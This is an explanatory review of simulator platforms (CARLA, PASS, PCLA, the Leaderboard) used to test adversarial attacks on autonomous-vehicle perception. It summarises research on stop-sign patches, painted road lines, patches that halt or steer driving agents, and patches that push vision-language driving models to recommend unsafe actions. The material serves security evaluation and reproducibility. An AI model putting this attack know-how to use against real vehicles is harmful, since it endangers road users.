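# Shared simulation platforms for reproducible adversarial attacks on autonomous vehicle perception

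## Why attacks on vehicle perception are tested in shared simulators

A self-driving car relies on perception, the software that uses sensor data to identify objects, lanes and signs and to estimate distances. The data come from cameras, radar, satellite positioning and LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures distance. Neural networks do much of this processing, and an outsider can cause them to make errors through an adversarial attack, which is a deliberate change to a model's input or to the scene the sensors record.

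Researchers have published attacks on vehicle perception since 2017, using stickers on signs, painted vehicles, lines on the road, and laser pulses that forge LiDAR readings. Each group has tended to build its own test, which makes results hard to repeat or compare. A shared simulation platform is a software package, usually built on a driving simulator, that gives every group the same road and weather, car and sensors, method of inserting attacks into the scene, and measure of success.

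### The altered stop sign

An attacker can cover part of a stop sign with an adversarial patch, a printed pattern optimised by computer to mislead a vision model. A person still reads STOP, but the car's object detector, the network that finds and labels things in a camera image, may report another object or nothing at all. *Talk Proposal* (Cornelius, Martin and colleagues, 2019) describes an attack of this kind called ShapeShifter, which produced printable stop signs that Faster R-CNN, a well-known detector, misclassified as other objects.

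This is a physical attack, because it changes the scene itself. A digital attack changes the sensor data after capture, for example by altering pixels on their way from the camera to the detector. Digital attacks are much easier to run, but rewriting the camera feed requires access to the car's computer, and an attacker with that access could probably do more harm in other ways. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022) left digital attacks out of *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), the main survey of the field, unless the original paper explained how someone could carry them out against a car.

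Whether the missed sign matters depends on the rest of the software. In a modular driving system, perception is the first of several stages. Tracking links detections from one camera frame to the next and keeps a record of each object. Prediction estimates where other road users will go. Planning chooses a path and a speed, and control converts the plan into steering, throttle and braking. Any of the later stages can compensate for earlier errors. If the detector finds the sign at 30 metres and loses it at 15, the tracker may still have the sign on record, so the car stops as usual.

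Researchers therefore measure attacks at two levels. Component-level evaluation tests one model in isolation, for example by measuring the share of frames in which a detector missed a stop sign. System-level evaluation measures how the whole vehicle drove, such as whether it crossed the stop line. The two results can differ completely. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested published stop-sign attacks both ways. The best attack succeeded against its detector 71.2% of the time, but no simulated car ran the sign.

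A system-level test normally has to be closed loop, meaning that the vehicle's actions change what its sensors see next. An open-loop test instead replays recorded sensor data and compares the system's output with what an expert driver did. *AD$^2$* (2026), a study of attacks on camera-based driving systems, treats open-loop tests as insufficient. When a recording shows a car approaching a stop sign, for example, the software's early decision to brake doesn't slow the car or change the later frames.

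Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, chose the published attacks that seemed most likely to work and tested them on four vehicle models from best-selling US brands, using stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs. Because carmakers do not disclose their software, these were transfer attacks, optimised against one recognition model and tested on another. Of 30 combinations of sign, attack method, source model and vehicle, 28 had no effect. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. But one of the attacks that did work succeeded every time against that car's sign recognition, so commercial cars can still be vulnerable.

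Most of the failures probably occurred because many commercial systems keep a detected sign in memory until the car has passed it. The researchers had to infer this from outside the system, because a test on a closed commercial car can show that an attack failed but gives little access to the stage that stopped it. An open driving program in a simulator can log the output of every stage.

### What a driving simulator supplies

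Much of this research uses CARLA (Car Learning to Act), an open-source simulator. Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues (2017) built it on the game engine Unreal Engine 4. Their paper, *CARLA*, argues for it largely on cost, since running even one robotic car takes significant money and staff. It adds that one car is far too few to collect the rare cases, and that staging some of them, such as a child running into the road, would be irresponsible. Commercial games such as Grand Theft Auto V already offered realistic cities, but they were closed products that allowed little control over the scene and gave no detailed feedback when a car broke a traffic rule.

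CARLA consists of a server, which runs and draws the simulated world, and a Python client, which receives sensor readings and sends back steering, acceleration and braking commands. The client can also reset the world, change the weather, add traffic or move a camera. At each step, the server moves the car, draws the view from its new position and returns that view to the client, which creates a closed loop without a physical vehicle.

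The first release had two towns, with 2.9 and 1.4 kilometres of road, and 18 combinations of weather and light. The game engine supplied the vehicle physics. Simulated drivers kept to their lanes and obeyed traffic lights, while pedestrians wandered, mostly on the pavements. A researcher could place any number of cameras on the car and set each one's position, angle and field of view. The developers trained their own driving models in the first town and kept the second for testing, so that a model could not succeed by memorising the streets.

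Ground truth, the exact state of the world at each moment, may be the most useful thing a simulator supplies for research on attacks. In real footage, a person has to mark where a sign is and estimate its distance. CARLA holds the position and outline of every vehicle and pedestrian, and it can output the true distance and category of every pixel. It also records collisions and the share of the car's footprint that lies in the wrong lane or on the pavement. A researcher can automatically compare each detection with the truth over thousands of frames, or give the planner perfect perception data to find out whether perception or planning caused a crash. The researcher can also repeat the same approach to a junction with and without an adversarial sticker, keeping everything else equal, provided they fix the simulator's random choices.

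CARLA has changed a good deal since 2017 and now has two development lines. *CARLA 0.10.0 Release with Unreal Engine 5.5!* (MattRoweEAIF, 2024), a post on the project's blog, announced a move to a newer engine with more realistic lighting and surface detail. The older line continued with version 0.9.16, announced in *CARLA 0.9.16 Release* (MattRoweEAIF, 2025), which can redraw scenes learned from real sensor recordings and connects directly to ROS 2, a common messaging system for robots. The version matters more for attacks than for most uses of a simulator, because an attack on a camera depends on the exact colours that reach the lens, and a different lighting engine can change them. Detectors in two studies described as "tested in CARLA" may therefore have received rather different images of the same sticker.

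### The first attacks in CARLA

Researchers proposed testing attacks in driving simulators before the shared platforms existed. *Towards a Simulation-based Framework for the Security Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, which dos Santos and Schoop presented at the sixth Embedded Security in Cars USA conference, describes an open-source simulator to which they added attacks on cameras as graphics effects. They also sketched a formal model for working through every combination of sensor and attack, and called their results preliminary.

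In 2019, Cornelius and colleagues at Intel and the Georgia Institute of Technology proposed testing attacks on vehicle perception in the CARLA simulator because of their experience with ShapeShifter. To make an adversarial stop sign, they had to design the pattern on a computer, print it and test it outdoors. They usually had to repeat this cycle several times because their model of lighting and viewing angle was never quite right. CARLA shortened the cycle, and its repeatable scenarios let the group see how well one pattern worked across many conditions.

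Cornelius and colleagues used a T-shirt pattern that made a detector label its wearer a bird. When they copied the existing design onto a CARLA pedestrian, it worked only from a limited set of camera positions. They then designed a new pattern in the simulator that covered the whole shirt and worked from several positions and from further away. In another demonstration, an ordinary detector recognised a stop sign from the depth image alone, which suggests that a car could check its camera against a sensor that paint does not affect. They acknowledged that a vandal has easier options, such as knocking the sign over, but replied that one should not underestimate the methods attackers will use.

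These were still tests of a detector. The same year, Boloor, He and colleagues (2019) moved from detection to driving in *Simple Physical Adversarial Examples against End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models*. They objected that earlier studies had scored prediction errors on still images or a fixed set of views and had ignored what happens once a car starts to move in response. They instead painted black lines on the road, which a human driver would take for skid marks, to attack two driving models that came with CARLA. Both models were end-to-end, meaning that a single network turns a camera image into steering and throttle commands without separate stages for tracking or planning.

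Some of the painted lines sent the car into the opposite lane, off the road or into a collision. Right turns were the most vulnerable and straight roads the least. When the group examined the network's internal activity, the lines seemed to produce patterns similar to those produced by a barrier in a left-hand bend, which would explain why the car swung left.

A longer study followed within months, and it contains a warning about measurement that applies to the whole field. Boloor, Garimella and colleagues (2019), in *Attacking Vision-based Perception in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models*, compared several scores that a search program could use to look for harmful lines. One score added up the steering angles $\theta_t$ over the frames in which the lines were visible:

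$$\sum_t \theta_t$$

Another added up the absolute differences from the angles $\theta_t^{0}$ in a run without any lines:

$$\sum_t \left|\theta_t - \theta_t^{0}\right|$$

The two ways of scoring a run look almost interchangeable. But on the right turn, over 600 simulated runs each, attacks using the simple sum led to collisions in 9.5% of runs and attacks using the other in 95.2%. The simple sum often failed because the driving model tended to recover. A swerve to one side and the correction back cancel out in the sum, so a run that ended badly could score much the same as a harmless one. The car, the road and the type of attack were the same throughout, so the tenfold difference in apparent danger came from the choice of score, which a reader could easily miss. Luring the car into a chosen turn without any infraction was much harder, with success rates between 0% and 25.9% across six combinations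 of intended and false direction.

The engineering behind this study also helps explain why shared platforms appeared. CARLA 0.8.2 could not add objects that were not already in its library, so Boloor and colleagues had to alter the simulator's source code, place a blank canvas on the road at chosen spots, write a small server to feed images to it, and compile their own version of CARLA. Unlike many groups, they published their code, but anyone who wanted to test a different attack on a newer version of CARLA would still have had to redo much of this work.

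These results are also dated because of the model attacked. Wong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, point out that earlier attacks on driving models in CARLA targeted a model from the era of CARLA 0.8. More recent driving agents, the complete programs that turn sensor data into steering, throttle and braking, combine the neural network with conventional controllers and rules based on satellite positioning. In their experiments, some of these parts overrode the output of a network that the attack had fooled.

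### Real cars and simulated ones

Testing a real car on a track provides the most convincing evidence, and a few groups have done it. Shen and colleagues estimate that each vehicle costs about $250,000. A group also needs access to a track and months of engineering, and must accept the risk of deliberately making a car drive incorrectly. In their comparison, real vehicles were better on fidelity, but simulation was better on affordability, safety, flexibility, efficiency and reproducibility.

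Wong and colleagues add that a group that builds its own vehicle and lays out a course on a university campus learns how an attack affects that vehicle on that course. Other researchers have neither the vehicle nor the course, so they cannot reproduce the result or find out whether it carries over to a different car.

One concern about simulators is that attacks tested with simulated stickers and lighting may not work the same way on real roads. Shen and colleagues considered the loss of fidelity tolerable for three reasons. Detection results in their simulator correlated well with a physical test of one stop-sign attack, simulators keep improving, and a practical attack should work in different surroundings, including simulated ones. The third reason may justify some doubt about an attack that fails in simulation, but it cannot show that the attack would fail on a road, where light and surfaces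 differ in ways the simulator may not reproduce. Their platform, PASS, runs mostly in simulation and reserves real vehicles for calibration and for scenes that are easy and safe to stage.

A detector can miss most signs while the car still drives normally. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites this finding as a reason for closed-loop tests on physical hardware. That position is partly compatible with the case for simulators. Hardware tests show whether an effect persists with real sensors, while a simulator can cover hundreds of combinations of speed, weather and position, too many to test on a track.

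### Why groups need the same test

The strongest evidence for a shared platform is how rarely researchers tested whole systems without one. Shen and colleagues reviewed 53 papers, mostly from leading conferences between 2017 and 2021. Some papers covered more than one component, which gave 63 attacks and defences in total. Only 16 of the 63 had any system-level evaluation. For camera object detection, the most heavily studied component, the share was 7.4%. In the survey's comparison with neighbouring fields, all the attack studies on drones and 94% of those on speech recognition tested the whole system.

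Published code was also scarce. Only 7 of 34 papers at security conferences came with code, as did only 1 of 12 papers on sensor attacks, compared with more than half of the papers at computer-vision and machine-learning conferences. The authors doubted that security researchers were less willing to share. Sensor attacks often involve custom lasers or radio equipment, which can't be shared online the way code can.

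These figures describe the field around 2021, and there seems to be no later count of the same things. The closest is a narrower count in *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 121 papers from 2015 to 2025 that also covers drones and ground robots. Of 59 attacks on object detection or localisation (working out the vehicle's own position), researchers had tested 4 against sensor fusion, the common practice of combining several sensors so that one can correct another. This does not show whether system-level testing has become more common since 2021, but it does show that most published attacks have not been tested against a defence that many self-driving cars have by default.

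Zhang and colleagues also give a reason to be careful with the term "system-level". Researchers often chain a detector, a tracker and a predictor together and treat the result as a driving system, but production-style software is more complicated. In Baidu's open-source Apollo, the neural predictor that earlier studies had attacked runs only when an object is close and the road has no clear lane markings. Apollo also smooths trajectories before prediction and may make no prediction for an object that is hardly moving. One published attack makes the system expect a parked car to pull out, a prediction that Apollo would never make. An improvised pipeline can therefore exaggerate an attack's effect, and outsiders may struggle to notice this if every group improvises a different pipeline.

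A 2023 stop-sign study shows how missing code makes published attacks hard to reproduce. Wang and colleagues selected the most effective published attack for each of four detectors. None came with source code, and the original authors could not provide it on request. The group rebuilt two attacks from their written descriptions and tested a third by printing sign images that its authors had shared. One rebuilt attack had a 61.0% success rate, close to the 63.5% in the original paper. The third attack succeeded only 5.2% of the time overall against Faster R-CNN, perhaps because the group's copy of the detector had different trained weights from the original. It is therefore unclear whether the attack is fragile or the different copy made the test unfair. A platform that distributes the attack together with the exact detector removes that doubt.

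Shared code would still leave one problem, which is that results from different driving conditions do not form a ranking. Speed shows this most simply. A car that brakes at a constant rate $a$ from speed $v$ needs a distance of

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

to stop, so at three times the speed it needs nine times the distance. Wang and colleagues use about 15 metres for 30 mph, and the same braking from 10 mph takes less than 2 metres. Now suppose that a sticker hides a sign over the last 20 metres and that the car's tracker remembers an unseen object for three seconds. At 30 mph the car starts to brake after 5 metres and comes to rest about 2.6 seconds after the sign vanished, with the sign still in memory. At 10 mph the car has no need to brake for the first four seconds. By then the tracker has dropped the sign, and the car drives through.

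The same sticker, with the same effect on the detector, can fail completely at one speed and succeed at another. If one group reports an attack at 10 mph and another reports a rival attack at 30 mph, readers cannot tell from the figures which is stronger. The shape of the road also affects the results. In the longer study by Boloor and colleagues, a search using the simple steering sum left the car safe in 99% of runs on a straight road and 72.2% on a right turn. Shen and colleagues concluded that system-level results can be compared only when the scenario is the same and the score is calculated the same way.

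Platforms for attacks on perception test a driving program by falsifying what the car sees, without changing the traffic. Benchmarks of dangerous traffic instead test it with hazardous behaviour by other road users, such as a cyclist who crosses its path. One such benchmark, *SafeBench* (Xu, Ding and colleagues, 2022), used CARLA to generate 2,352 scenarios from eight types of pre-crash situation.

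*Advancing Security in Software-Defined Vehicles* (2025), a general survey of vehicle security, found that no simulation environment had become the community's standard, and warned that small differences in attack settings or scoring can materially change an outcome. Wong and colleagues see the CARLA Leaderboard as a model for a shared platform. Teams have submitted driving agents to this public competition since 2019, many with code and trained weights. The agents all use the same interface, are tested in the same scenarios and are scored the same way. The researchers attacked three of them without changing the agents' code, and proposed a second leaderboard on which attackers and defenders would compete in standardised environments.

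## Choosing the driving system to attack and connecting it to the simulator

To test an altered stop sign in a simulator, a researcher must first choose the software that will process the camera images. The target can be a single model, such as an object detector, a modular pipeline that runs from detection to control, or a complete driving agent that another group has already built and trained. This choice largely determines how much work the study takes and limits what the result can show.

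### A single model, a pipeline or a complete agent

A single model is the easiest target to set up. The researcher places a camera in the simulated world, runs the detector on its images and compares the output with the simulator's ground truth. The car doesn't have to drive itself, because the camera can follow a fixed path. With no other software involved, any error comes from the model, and the researcher can measure how the error varies with distance, angle or weather.

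CARLA-A3 is a toolkit for tests of this kind. Lan, Choong and colleagues (2024) divide it into five modules in *Demo*. A scenario module sets up the scene, including cloud and rain. An attack generator produces adversarial textures (images wrapped around three-dimensional objects in the simulator), and an injection module applies them to an object such as a stop sign. The other two modules run the object detector and score its output. In one demonstration, the researchers repeated a scene with patches from four attack methods, changing only the patch. In another, they compared a clean and an adversarial stop sign in different weather. The toolkit has no tracker, planner or controller, so it cannot show whether a car would have stopped.

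That gap can be large. Shen and colleagues cite an estimate that an attack could fool a camera detector 98% of the time and still fail to affect object tracking. Simple arithmetic makes this less surprising. Suppose that a tracker deletes an object only after 60 missed frames in a row, or two seconds of video at 30 frames per second. If each frame independently has a 98% chance of a miss, the chance of missing all 60 is

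$$0.98^{60} \approx 0.30$$

so in any given two seconds the tracker would probably keep the object.

A modular pipeline includes the tracker and everything after it, so it can show whether a perception error changes the car's path and, if it doesn't, which stage stopped the error. But researchers have to choose the detector, tracker and planner, set their parameters and connect them, and these choices affect the result. For example, a tracker that keeps an undetected sign for one second is much easier to defeat than one that keeps it for three. Researchers can avoid some of these decisions by using a full-stack system such as Apollo or Autoware, two open-source programs that can drive real vehicles, but these take more work to install and adapt.

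A complete driving agent comes with its weights, controller and safety rules already set, so the researcher cannot tune the target to suit the attack, even by accident. Other groups can also download the same agent. But a published agent may be quite unlike the software in commercial cars, and an end-to-end agent may have no separate detector whose output researchers can check. A published agent may also drive badly even when it isn't attacked, so a study needs runs without the attack as a baseline.

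### How PASS connects a driving system to a simulator

PASS, the platform that accompanied the 2022 survey, is a useful reference design because it separates parts that one-off tests tend to mix together. The five parts are a driving model, a simulated vehicle and world, a bridge between the two, attack and defence plugins, and a metric library (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2022).

The driving model is the software under attack. Users can choose a full-stack system or assemble a modular pipeline by listing its components in a readable configuration file. They can replace the detector by editing an entry in that file, without changing the rest of the program. The prototype offered three versions of the pipeline, which differed in whether they used a map and whether they combined data from several sensors. It also ran Apollo and Autoware.

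The prototype simulated the vehicle and its surroundings with SVL, an industry-grade simulator, instead of CARLA. Readable scenario files specify the road, the traffic, the car's starting position and its sensors. A real car can replace the simulator because the driving model only exchanges messages with the bridge. Shen and colleagues' project page lists two such vehicles, a Lincoln MKZ sedan and a car-sized chassis, both with LiDAR, radar and cameras.

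The bridge carries sensor readings to the driving model and returns steering, throttle and braking commands. Users can register functions, called hooks, that the bridge runs on each message before passing it on. For example, a hook that shifts every satellite position two metres to the left would simulate a forged position signal without changing the simulator or the driving software.

Researchers add attacks and defences through Python interfaces called plugins, and Shen and colleagues define three types. The physical-world interface loads flat images or three-dimensional objects into the scene at any location. It suits printed patches, painted vehicles and oddly shaped obstacles, which the simulated camera then records. The sensor interface changes data on the bridge after capture, so researchers can use it to forge satellite positions and LiDAR points. A defence can use the same interface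 to check incoming data.

The cyber-layer interface, which Hu and colleagues called "AD-internal", adds or replaces components inside the driving system. An attacker might use it to swap in a detector with a hidden backdoor, while a defender might add a component that checks whether the sensors agree. Only 11.1% of the attacks in the survey worked at this layer, so few published attacks need this interface.

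The metric library collects measurements from all the other parts. From one run, it calculates both system-level results (collisions, lane departures and delays for the whole vehicle) and a component-level result (the share of frames in which the attack fooled the detector).

Fixed interfaces reduce the integration code that researchers have to write. Running five attacks against four driving systems takes 20 integrations if every pairing needs its own code, but nine if each attack and each system connects once to a shared platform. Each system also receives the attack in the same form and at the same place in the scene, which removes one reason for results to differ.

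The attack may still suit one system better than another. A patch made for one detector becomes a transfer attack when a different detector is plugged in. Wong and colleagues also note that driving agents use different numbers of cameras at different resolutions, so a patch of one standard size is unlikely to work across all of them, and they made separate patches for each agent. If a patch defeats system A but not system B, B may be more robust, or it may just have a coarser camera.

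Two hacking contests in 2020 and 2021 used early versions of PASS and drew more than 100 teams. In one challenge, contestants designed a patch for the side of a truck, meant to make an approaching car crash into it. Hu and colleagues describe an entry that fooled the detector more than 60% of the time, yet the car avoided the truck because the tracker still had a record of the truck. Only a few entries caused collisions, by hiding the truck for many consecutive frames. All five winning teams at the second contest found the platform helpful, but two suggested offering it as an online service because it needed so much computing hardware.

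The developers said they would make PASS fully open source, but the project page offers the code only to selected collaborators, who have to request it by email. According to the page, the group also failed to rebuild one of the three attacks in its stop-sign tests, although the PASS paper describes all three as reproduced. The group instead generated missed detections at the rates given in that attack's original paper, which tests how the pipeline responds to missed signs but does not test the patch itself. Defeating a tracker takes long runs of misses, and the substitute would probably produce fewer of these than a real patch if the group drew each frame's result independently.

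### The leaderboard's inputs and outputs

The CARLA Leaderboard has a narrower interface than PASS. It specifies how an agent connects to a vehicle, but has no built-in place for attacks. CARLA's *Get started with Leaderboard 1.0* requires each agent to be a Python class with a few standard methods. `setup` prepares the agent, and `sensors` lists the sensors it needs. At every time step, the leaderboard passes the latest sensor data to `run_step`, which returns a control command with values such as steering, throttle and brake.

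An agent may have up to four cameras, one LiDAR, two radars, one satellite-positioning receiver, one inertial sensor (which measures acceleration and rotation) and a speedometer. Teams can mount them anywhere within three metres of the vehicle's reference point along each axis, but most other sensor settings are fixed. CARLA's *Get started with Leaderboard 2.1* documents the current version, which allows up to eight cameras, two LiDARs and four radars.

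The agent also receives its route, which CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 1.0* defines as a list of points, each with a command such as "turn left at the intersection" or "continue in the current lane". The points can be hundreds of metres apart, so the agent must still use its sensors to follow the road. Entrants in the SENSORS track get only the route and the sensors, while those in the MAP track can also request a detailed road map.

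Agents may not use the simulator's ground truth, and teams that break this rule face a ban. The rule also matters for attack research, because no sticker could hide a stop sign from an agent that read the sign's position directly from CARLA.

At the end of each route, the leaderboard records infractions and the distance covered, and combines them into a driving score. It ends a route early if the agent strays more than 30 metres from its path or takes no action for 180 simulated seconds. Researchers can use these records unchanged to measure an attack. For example, a patch that makes the car stop permanently appears in the records as an incomplete route.

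Connecting an existing agent to a new experiment is harder than it looks from this interface. The leaderboard's code also runs the traffic, and users can set the number of other vehicles and pedestrians but cannot directly choose where each one starts or goes. *PCLA* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and Tonella, 2025) presents a framework, Pretrained CARLA Leaderboard Agents, that runs published agents outside the leaderboard environment.

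The user gives PCLA a vehicle, a route and the name of an agent. The framework attaches the sensors the agent requires, converts the route into the right format and returns a control command for each frame. The user can apply the command to the ego vehicle, the simulated car under test, or feed it to a program that searches for a stronger attack. The user can test another agent by changing the name.

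PCLA started with nine agents in 2025, and its *PCLA* repository now has 36, drawn from 15 projects. The trained weights are available as a 14.5 GB archive, *PCLA* (2025), with a checksum that lets another group confirm it has the same file. This partly addresses the doubt about detector weights in the 2023 stop-sign study. Such archives matter because competition websites change. Wong and colleagues report that the leaderboard lost its historical performance records when it moved to a new host in 2025.

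The framework also lets agents run in newer versions of CARLA than the one the leaderboard required. A newer version may render scenes differently from the images an agent was trained on, so researchers should check that the agent drives normally there before adding an attack.

Even an agent that drives well may be unsuitable for a particular attack. For *Dynamic Deception*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) needed an agent that stopped fully at stop signs and kept driving when there was no sign. Of the 27 agents then in PCLA, only SimLingo did both. The researchers suggest that the leaderboard's mild penalty for running a stop sign gave developers little reason to train agents to stop. Without a run without the patch for comparison, a sign-hiding patch could seem to work on one of the other 26 agents when that agent would have run the stop sign anyway.

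### The Carnegie Mellon study

In November 2025, Wong and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University published their attacks on leaderboard agents. They first reviewed nine agents with open-source code, submitted between 2019 and 2023. Early agents often turned camera images directly into control commands. Later ones more often predicted waypoints, the points the car should pass through next, and some added LiDAR.

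The group chose three agents that used cameras without LiDAR but differed in their outputs. Rails (2021) predicts control commands directly, NEAT (2021) predicts waypoints, and TCP (2022) predicts both. The researchers used the submitted code, settings and weights unmodified for the main tests.

An agent that predicts waypoints needs a controller to convert them into steering and throttle. NEAT and TCP use a PID controller (proportional, integral, derivative), a standard method that calculates a correction from the current error, the accumulated past error and the rate at which the error is changing. In its general form,

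$$u(t)=K_p e(t)+K_i\int_0^t e(\tau)\,d\tau+K_d\frac{de(t)}{dt}$$

For steering, $e(t)$ is roughly the angle between the car's heading and the direction of the waypoints, which the study calls the aim angle. The output $u(t)$ is the steering command, and the three constants $K$ set the weight of each term. Because the command also depends on past errors, a brief change in the predicted waypoints need not produce an equal change in steering.

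Both agents also compare the waypoints with the route. If the waypoints point too far away from the next satellite-positioning target, the agent steers towards the target instead. Rails does not receive these targets.

The attacks were white-box with respect to the neural network, since the attacker knew its weights. The attacker did not know about the controller or the rules, and could not alter the satellite or LiDAR data. The attacker could only place printed patches at a chosen location and could not change them afterward. The patches did not have to look innocent, because the study assumed that nobody in the car was watching the road.

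The researchers tested all three agents in Town 2, an urban map in CARLA, on one straight stretch of road and at one right turn. Without patches, the agents drove through both places with no infractions. The researchers ran each agent through the location several times to collect camera images, which they used to optimise a patch. They then loaded the patch into the simulator, let the agent drive, and used the leaderboard's own measures to judge whether the attack had succeeded.

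For an agent that predicts waypoints $(x_i,y_i)$, with the car at $(0,0)$, the stopping attack tried to minimise

$$A(t)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left\lVert(x_i,y_i)\right\rVert^2$$

The sum is small when all the waypoints lie close to the car, which leaves the controller with nowhere further to drive. For agents that predict commands directly, the attack's objective was to increase braking.

On TCP, the group compared four conditions on the straight road: no patch, a patch of random noise, a patch optimised without allowing for CARLA's lighting, and a patch optimised to allow for it. The car stopped only for the patch that allowed for lighting, and three repeats gave the same result. The noise patch was a control, and it showed that the car was not stopping for just any strange object on the road. Patches that allowed for lighting also stopped NEAT and Rails, and neither agent completed its route.

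Steering attacks were much less effective. The researchers tested them only on TCP and NEAT. The patches were meant to send the car left into the opposite lane on the straight road and to make it continue forward at the right turn. None of the patches worked at first.

The recorded values showed where the attacks had failed. On the straight road, the patches made TCP's network predict a left turn, but the agent sent no left-turn command to the car. At the bend, the patches made both agents' networks predict a weaker right turn, but the actual steering stayed close to normal. A test of the networks alone would have counted these attacks as successful.

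To find out what had protected the agents, the group switched off the route rules and repeated the attacks. It also tested this more directly by ignoring the network and setting the aim angle to a constant wrong value.

| Agent | Patch, rules on | Patch, rules off | Constant aim angle, rules on | Constant aim angle, rules off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | Stayed in lane | Left lane | Stayed in lane | Left lane |
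| NEAT | Followed the turn | Followed the turn | Stayed in lane | Left lane |

TCP resisted the patches because of its rules. Even a constant wrong angle could not make the car leave its lane while the rules were on, but the patches worked once the rules were turned off. NEAT still took the bend normally with its rules off, probably because its PID controller gave it further protection. But the same controller did not block the constant wrong angle, which suggests that the patch's effect on the network was too weak or too brief to change the steering.

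Wong and colleagues then analysed the routes in the leaderboard's scenarios and concluded that TCP's rules alone make steering attacks impossible at at least 30% of the locations in Town 2. They derived this figure from the routes and the rules, and tested patches at only two places. Attacks might also fail at the other locations, either because of the controller or because a strong enough patch is difficult to make.

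Stopping attacks probably got past these protections because the rules check direction. When a car has stopped in its lane, its route still points the right way, so a direction check doesn't make the agent start moving again. A rule that checked the cause of the stop might have helped, although it would also have to recognise the many good reasons for stopping.

The evidence is limited to two locations in one town, three camera-based agents from 2021 and 2022, and attackers who had the network's weights. The group reports three repeats only for the stopping test on TCP. It also reports no steering attack on Rails, which would have been a particularly useful test of the explanation for TCP and NEAT. Rails predicts control commands directly and receives no satellite targets, so if that explanation is right, Rails should be easier to steer off course.

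The steering failures may also make the agents look safer than they are. The patches were designed without knowledge of the rules, and an attacker who knew them might find a pattern that shifts the car gradually while staying within the permitted deviation. Wong and colleagues recommend that future studies consider attackers who know an agent's code and configuration. Earlier research also found that the rules can cause driving errors when there is no attack, and they are only as reliable as the position signal.

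### Research agents or production-style software

The choice of leaderboard agents is open to dispute. Wong and colleagues argue that Apollo, Autoware and PASS are much harder for a new group to use than leaderboard agents. In their view, researchers using these platforms have to put together their own self-driving vehicle, including its hardware and software modules, so each study has a custom system and custom scenarios. Publicly available models for other simulators are also rare. Leaderboard agents come ready to run and vary enough in design for researchers to see which parts make a difference.

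This description is a little unfair to PASS, which runs mostly in simulation and was designed to remove much of that work through configuration files and plugins. But its code release is restricted, which is a barrier that leaderboard agents don't have.

The argument for using the heavier platforms is that they are closer to deployed systems. Shen and colleagues wrote in 2022 that industry mainly used modular designs, because engineers can more easily debug them, interpret their outputs and build in safety rules, and that end-to-end systems were demonstrations. Industry practice may have changed since, but leaderboard agents remain research software, and Wong and colleagues say that, as far as they know, no deployed vehicle uses any of the agents they attacked.

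For comparing many agents or attacks, the leaderboard's low resource requirements seem to matter more. But whether an attack succeeds or fails against TCP or NEAT is weak evidence of how it would affect cars on the road. An attack that stops TCP might fail against Apollo because of a tracker, and a commercial car might lack the particular rule that kept TCP in its lane. Wong and colleagues accept that the heavier platforms are better for showing that a specific attack is realistic, and suggest extending leaderboard-style testing to them.

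### Newer agents

Several studies from 2026 test newer designs or agents with more sensors. *AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) attacked TransFuser and InterFuser, two leaderboard agents that combine cameras with LiDAR. The attacks altered only the camera images, with simulated blur, coloured strips like those from electromagnetic interference, and false objects. Blurring every frame cut TransFuser's driving score from 100 to 0.13 and InterFuser's from 74.2 to 1.5, even though the LiDAR still worked normally.

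Attacks generally reduced InterFuser's performance less than TransFuser's, which Sahu and colleagues attribute to a safety controller that restricts InterFuser's actions. This fits the Carnegie Mellon finding that parts outside the main network can change the outcome of an attack. But the controller also made InterFuser drive so cautiously that it ran out of time on the clean route after covering 74% of the distance.

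The smaller differences in this study are less reliable because all the driving tests used one 1,130-metre route in Town 1, and each score seems to come from a single run. InterFuser sometimes scored 100 under electromagnetic interference, higher than with no attack. Medium interference on every fourth frame did not change TransFuser's score, but the same interference on every eleventh frame cut it to 21.6. The researchers suggest that the result depends on which part of the scene the distortion covers. Ordinary variation between runs could also explain some of the difference.

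SimLingo, the agent that obeyed stop signs, uses a language model to interpret camera images and converts the text into driving commands. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues tried to make it stop for a sign that wasn't there. They hid a stop-sign pattern in a picture of a red camellia and put the picture on pedestrians' T-shirts at a junction in Town 7. A single pedestrian never made the car stop in ten runs, and neither did two pedestrians standing still. When two pedestrians each wore half of the picture and walked alongside the car, it stopped in five of ten runs.

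In the control runs, two moving pedestrians wearing the ordinary flower, with no adversarial pattern, stopped the car in three runs out of ten, and two in plain shirts stopped it once. With so few runs, the difference between three stops with the ordinary flower and five with the adversarial pattern could easily be chance (Fisher's exact test gives $p \approx 0.65$). The agent also reported a stop sign about equally often for both, 23.0 times per run for the ordinary flower and 22.3 for the pattern. The experiment is fairly good evidence that two moving people are more effective than one, but there is little evidence that the optimised pattern added anything to a red flower.

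Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*, compared Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD, three other vision-language driving models, which take in images and respond in text. They wanted camera-only systems with public code and different designs, and found only these three suitable among more than 20. In CARLA's Town 4, they placed patches on a bus-shelter advertisement beside a crossing and on a motorway billboard. The attacker could query the models but not access their weights.

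With the patches, the models recommended the attacker's chosen unsafe action, such as accelerating towards a pedestrian, in 73.5% to 76.0% of frames. Without the patches, they gave inappropriate recommendations in 3.8% to 6.3% of frames. The errors typically lasted for 6.2 to 7.8 consecutive frames sampled half a second apart, which is long enough to matter in traffic. Although the group ran the scenarios in closed loop, the success rate counts recommendations and does not measure how often the car hit the pedestrian or the barrier. Given the results for TCP and NEAT, a wrong recommendation cannot be assumed to lead to a wrong manoeuvre.

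*Off the Rails* (2026) covers generative planners, which produce possible paths for the car and score them to choose one. It used recorded driving logs from the NAVSIM benchmark, not a closed loop. Physical-style patches raised the rate at which one planner, DiffusionDrive, came within a dangerously short time of a collision from 4.9% to 22.8%. On a single log, even a random texture had a nominal attack success rate of 100% against one of the other planners, but that planner's collision rate did not change.

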